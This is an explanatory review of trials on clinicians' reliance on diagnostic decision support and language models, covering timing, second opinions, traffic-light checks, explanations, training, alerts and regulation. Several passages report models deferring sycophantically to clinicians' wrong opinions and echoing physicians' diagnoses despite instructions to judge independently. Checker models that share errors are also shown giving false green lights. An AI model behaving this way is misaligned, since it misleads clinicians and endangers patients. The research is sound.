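The researchers then built the early list into a working record system. In Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues' *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), 34 GPs saw actors playing patients in ten-minute appointments, and the list appeared as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit. GPs' accuracy was 49.5% with their usual system and 58.3% with the list. They always used the list in their second session, but practice probably does not explain the gain, because accuracy did not clearly improve from patient to patient within either session.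 GPs also entered about 12 coded symptoms and signs per patient with the list, compared with fewer than two with their usual system. With the usual system, most wrote their notes only at the end, when a doctor may remember mainly what fits the conclusion.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether doctors would resist wrong advice. In the online experiment, the list shown to GPs always included the right diagnosis. A real program would sometimes omit it, and a doctor who saw 17 plausible suggestions might then conclude that there was nothing else to consider.

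It is also unclear why early suggestions help. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues expected them to make doctors less certain of their first idea in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022). In the first of three experiments, 194 family doctors gave an initial diagnosis in two cases, saw a list of suggested diagnoses in one of them, and then read further findings. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with a list and 47% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors who were more certain at the start changed their diagnosis less often. Kourtidis and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees their own idea on the list may even become more confident in it. But these doctors had already typed in a diagnosis when the list appeared, which may have weakened its effect.

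*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. In the study, 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians were given 16 written cases, half easy and half hard. Some used Isabel when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and others used it after reading the whole case. The early users' final lists had slightly more diagnoses (7.1 against 6.2) but included the right one less often (25% against 30%).

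The late group listed the right diagnosis 21% of the time after reading the whole case but before using Isabel. Late use added about nine points to this rough baseline, and early use added about four.

Early suggestions had more opportunity to help in Kostopoulou's experiments, where GPs had to decide what to ask and an early reminder of embolism could prompt a question about recent surgery. Sibbald's participants received the whole case regardless of which diagnoses they were considering, and the program had much less information to work with when they used it early. This difference would explain the conflicting results, though Kostopoulou and colleagues measured how much GPs asked and did not report whether they asked better questions. For the breathless woman whose knee operation went unmentioned, an early list seems more useful, because a program consulted late would have had only the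 information the doctor had already gathered.

### AI as first or second opinion

With a language model, the order also matters because the model can read the clinician's opinion too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents. They reused the six cases and the scoring from the 2024 trial in which GPT-4 had barely helped. A long prompt told GPT-4 to analyse each case itself and then compare its analysis with the physician's. GPT-4 then produced a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis, with a short critique of each, and invited the physician to discuss it.

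The 27 physicians in the first-opinion group gave the model the case and could read its answer before forming their own. The 43 in the second-opinion group first worked alone with ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and kept or revised those answers. The second group's initial answers were the baseline for both groups.

| Experiment and measure | Without the tool | Tool used early | Tool used late |
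|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulou and colleagues: correct diagnosis | 63% | 69% | 65% |
| Sibbald and colleagues: right diagnosis on the list | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| Everett and colleagues: score for the whole case | 75% | 85% | 82% |

Both orders improved physicians' scores, by 9.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) when they saw the model's opinion first and 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) when they saw it second. The 3.0-point difference between the orders could be due to chance. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score. Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than the others on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient.

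Harm can be examined more closely in the second-opinion group, because the researchers had each physician's answer before and after the second opinion. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8%. Nearly all the falls were by one point out of four. These counts are not adoption and resistance rates, because a score can fall in cases other than those where the model had the diagnosis wrong and the physician had it right. Nobody planted errors in the model's advice, so the trial cannot show whether its critique helped physicians resist them. At least one physician did catch a mistake, pointing out that a patient the model had described as having a fever had a temperature of only 99.6°F.

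Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design, because both trials used the same cases and the model alone did about equally well in each. That is plausible, but the physicians also differed. In the 2024 trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The second-opinion group also looked at each case twice, and no group reconsidered its answers without the model. Both groups could see the comparison of opinions, so the trial cannot isolate the critique's effect.

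When the model was given the physician's initial diagnoses first, it seemed to be influenced by them, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to diagnose independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them and 3% when it was not. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

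Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's opinion affected the diagnoses listed by 21 versions of eight models. They gave each model 61 difficult published cases, either alone or with a clinician's opinion. When an expert's opinion included the right diagnosis, the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it. When the opinion left it out, they listed it 5.4 points less often than when working alone. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but close to zero for the most resistant version of Gemini 3 Pro.

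Models that rarely change a right answer when a clinician disagrees may also rarely correct a wrong one. GPT-4o always corrected its wrong answer when a clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also changed 97% of its right answers when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length before answering changed only 6% to 7% of their right answers, but corrected only 26% to 28% of their wrong ones. Clinicians' resistance and adoption rates show the same trade-off.

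When the researchers added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the prompt before the clinician's opinion, three newer models recovered the correct diagnoses they had missed because of misleading opinions, and they still benefited from expert ones. The simulations involved no clinicians, so they did not test whether doctors would admit doubt in this way or whether the better answers would change their decisions.

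Software could keep the doctor and the model from anchoring on each other's opinions by having the doctor record a diagnosis that the model cannot see, and then showing both opinions together. Telling the model to ignore a diagnosis it has already read would not be enough. Comparing the two opinions may matter more than the order in which they are formed. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that physicians became substantially more accurate whether they consulted the AI after reaching a diagnosis or while still working it out.

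### Warning cues from other models

A warning cue shows clinicians how far to trust a particular piece of advice. One such cue combined a statement about the model's accuracy with a traffic-light rating from three other models. It raised scores by 7.6 percentage points in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians using ChatGPT-5.1.

Telling doctors that a model is right in, say, 85% of cases can correct their general level of trust, but they still can't tell which answers are wrong. On its own, this information would mostly raise one of the two rates and lower the other. A traffic light changes from case to case, so it can raise both rates if red appears mainly on wrong advice and green mainly on right advice. Doctors can then check red answers more carefully and accept green ones more readily. The colour also saves them some of the work of judging each answer. The physicians saw the accuracy figure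 and the traffic light together, so the 7.6-point gain does not show how much each contributed. Because the score is an average, it also does not show how much of the gain came from resisting wrong advice.

The rating is reliable only to the extent that the checking models make different mistakes from the model they check. Suppose the main model is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, each of three checkers misses 20% of those errors, and the light turns green only if all three approve. About one wrong answer gets a green light if the checkers miss errors independently (150 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.2), but 30 wrong answers get one if all three miss the same errors.

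There is good evidence that models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models used as judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

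equivalent number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges this gives 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. Three checkers with the same correlation would be worth about two.

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Medical questions may differ, but a rare disease that looks like a common one could mislead several models in the same way.

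A false green light could be worse than no light. In the skin-disease experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the resistance rate was 65% overall, 92% when no citation seemed to support the model and 35% when one did. If red and green lights had the same effects as absent and apparent support, average resistance would be about 92% with independent checkers and 81% with checkers that all fail together. The lights would still help overall, but resistance would fall from 65% to 35% in the 30 cases with a false green light. This is only an illustration, because a coloured light may not affect people as a citation does. To test this, researchers would have to plant errors that the checking models approve and report those cases separately.

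### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation is supposed to let the clinician check the reasoning behind advice. On an X-ray, it can be a mark showing where the software found something. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested such marks alongside written advice that was always correct. The marks raised the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be chance. They may have benefited less because they already knew where to look. The marks can therefore help doctors follow good advice, but the experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not test whether they help doctors reject it. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, marking the image did not significantly reduce the harm from biased models.

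More explanation can make people accept advice more often without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave people advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time, with or without explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The share of decisions in which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. The additions led people to follow the AI more often but did not change how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Following all the advice would have scored 75%, so following it more often would raise the score even if judgement did not improve.

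Explanations seem to help most when they make the software's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Sánchez adds that many explanations are produced after the prediction and only approximate how the software reached it, so an explanation can look sound when the prediction is wrong.

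A confidence display shows how sure the software is. It may help, because Gaube and colleagues found that doctors who accepted wrong advice about X-rays were less confident in their diagnoses. A display showing that the software was also unsure might have persuaded them to look again, but the researchers did not test one. Results from other fields are mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites experiments in which marking the uncertain words in a language model's answer reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down, and did not reliably help them follow good advice and reject bad advice. A simple warning that stayed on the screen was also effective in some of this work.

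Software can also withhold a prediction when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who diagnosed and chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more disease. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, much as readers searched less well for cancers that the software had not marked. If so, a screen that shows "no reliable prediction for this patient" should work better than a blank space.

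### Making clinicians commit, choose or reconsider

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, requires clinicians to give their own answer before they see the advice, or to think again afterwards, so that they do not accept it automatically. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in tasks with a single decision, these measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites an experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three different forcing measures all failed. They worked least well among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

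Clinicians who commit to an answer first may keep it whether it is right or wrong. After committing to an estimate, the Danish GPs gave too little weight to an AI prediction but not to a dipstick result, so commitment cannot fully explain why they underweighted the AI. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts had judged every image alone beforehand, but some still changed a right answer to a wrong one that matched the AI's. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI also relied on it more, so a clinician's confidence is a poor signal of when to intervene.

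Designers can also have the software offer several options instead of one answer and let the clinician choose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, expected this to protect doctors from poor advice. They gave 228 US critical-care physicians up to six difficult sepsis cases and asked how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The AI either recommended one treatment, listed two or three to consider, or listed one to three to avoid.

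| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Recommending a single treatment worked best, although that treatment was usually not the optimal one. Its advantage over showing options to avoid was statistically significant, but no format was significantly better than working without AI.

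Physicians who saw one AI recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% among those working alone, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a similar treatment, such as the same drug dose with less fluid, and these choices were often optimal. Some participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians who saw several options complained of confusion more often. Physicians also avoided good treatments that the AI had wrongly warned against.

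Sivaraman's experiment is evidence against the idea that less directive advice is automatically safer. However, it concerned treatment, where a doctor can adjust a dose, and there is no similar middle option when deciding between heart failure and an embolism. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues is a closer comparison for diagnosis. Its radiologists also seemed to do worst with a list when GPT-4 was wrong, although the model had failed on different cases in each format.

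### Training

Training could teach clinicians how a tool fails, so that they know when to check it. Gaube and colleagues suggest letting doctors practise on cases chosen to reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which some of the AI's advice is deliberately wrong. It also recommends a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with what the doctor finds at the bedside.

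There is little evidence that training reduces these errors. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were still misled after a 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure the course's effect. The best randomised comparison is still Skitka's flying task. Explaining omission and commission errors to participants reduced only commission errors, and instructing them to verify the aid's advice reduced neither. Training that tells doctors to "use your own judgement" is more like the instruction to verify than the explanation of errors.

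Coaching clinical officers in Nairobi to respond to red alerts made sense because they were ignoring sound advice, but the same coaching could do harm with a less accurate tool. Training therefore has to be specific to the software, and its benefits may be lost when the software is updated. Researchers could test a training course by randomly assigning physicians to take it or not, then giving both groups the same mix of right and wrong advice, including cases in which the tool leaves something out. If the trained physicians rejected more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice, the course would have taught them only to distrust the tool.

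### Redesigned alerts

Alerts need a different remedy, because clinicians dismiss most of them and most of those dismissals may be justified. The most direct remedy is to remove useless alerts. This saves clinicians time even if they pay no more attention to the alerts that remain, but the hospital may also remove a few that matter.

A small rise in the share of relevant alerts that clinicians act on can offset this risk. Suppose 73 of 1,000 alerts are relevant, as in the chart review described earlier, and clinicians act on 29 of them (40%). If a hospital removes half of all alerts, including four relevant ones by mistake, clinicians would only have to act on 42% of the remaining 69 relevant alerts to catch as many problems as before. The right measure of success is thus the number of relevant alerts that clinicians act on, not the override rate.

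Severity tiers are meant to reserve interruptions for the most serious risks. At the hospital with three tiers of prescription alerts, mandatory alerts stopped nearly every prescription they applied to, while reminders stopped almost none. The tiers covered different prescriptions, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the design, but they suggest that moving an alert to the lowest tier may have almost the same effect as switching it off. But in the warfarin trial, a hard stop delayed or blocked needed treatment for some patients, so hard stops suit orders that are almost never justified, and few diagnostic decisions are that clear.

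Hospitals can also reduce interruptions by giving advice when the clinician can use it. In the second experiment by Kostopoulou and colleagues, the early list appeared when the GP entered the reason for the visit, before the GP had made any decision that it might contradict. The average consultation lasted 14.4 minutes with the list and 13.7 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors might pay less attention to such a list after seeing it many times, but the experiment could not test this because each GP saw only six patients.

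### What the rules ask of human review

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies these conditions in guidance last revised in January 2026.

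The previous version, from 2022, warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, and it generally treated such software as a device. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The experiments by Sivaraman and Spitzer give little support to the older view that lists are safer. They also do not support the remaining condition, that physicians be able to review the basis for the advice. Physicians who can review it may not do so, as those who accepted irrelevant citations showed.

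Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. In late 2026 this duty did not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these devices, and the EU has moved to postpone it to August 2028.

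Knowing that a tool can be wrong and being free to override it are weak protection by themselves. In nearly all of the experiments on wrong advice, participants were free to reject it, and many followed it anyway. If a tool is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, a clinician who is right 70% of the time and makes errors independently of the tool would have got 10.5 of those 15 right alone. If the clinician keeps those right answers 65% of the time when the tool's advice is wrong (a resistance rate of 0.65), they catch 6.8 of the tool's errors, fewer than half. Even perfect resistance would catch only 70%, because reviewers cannot be expected to notice mistakes they would have made themselves. The same clinician would also reject about nine of the tool's correct answers that would have fixed their own errors.

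Reviewing individual cases cannot reveal that a tool performs poorly across many patients, as happened with the first Epic sepsis model. Sánchez proposes that hospitals also track how often clinicians' judgments differ from the software's output and test how well clinicians perform unaided, though nobody has yet shown that these measures predict harm. The evidence supports keeping a clinician who can reject a tool's advice, particularly one who has examined the patient and has information the software lacks, but it does not support treating that clinician's approval as proof that the advice was safe.
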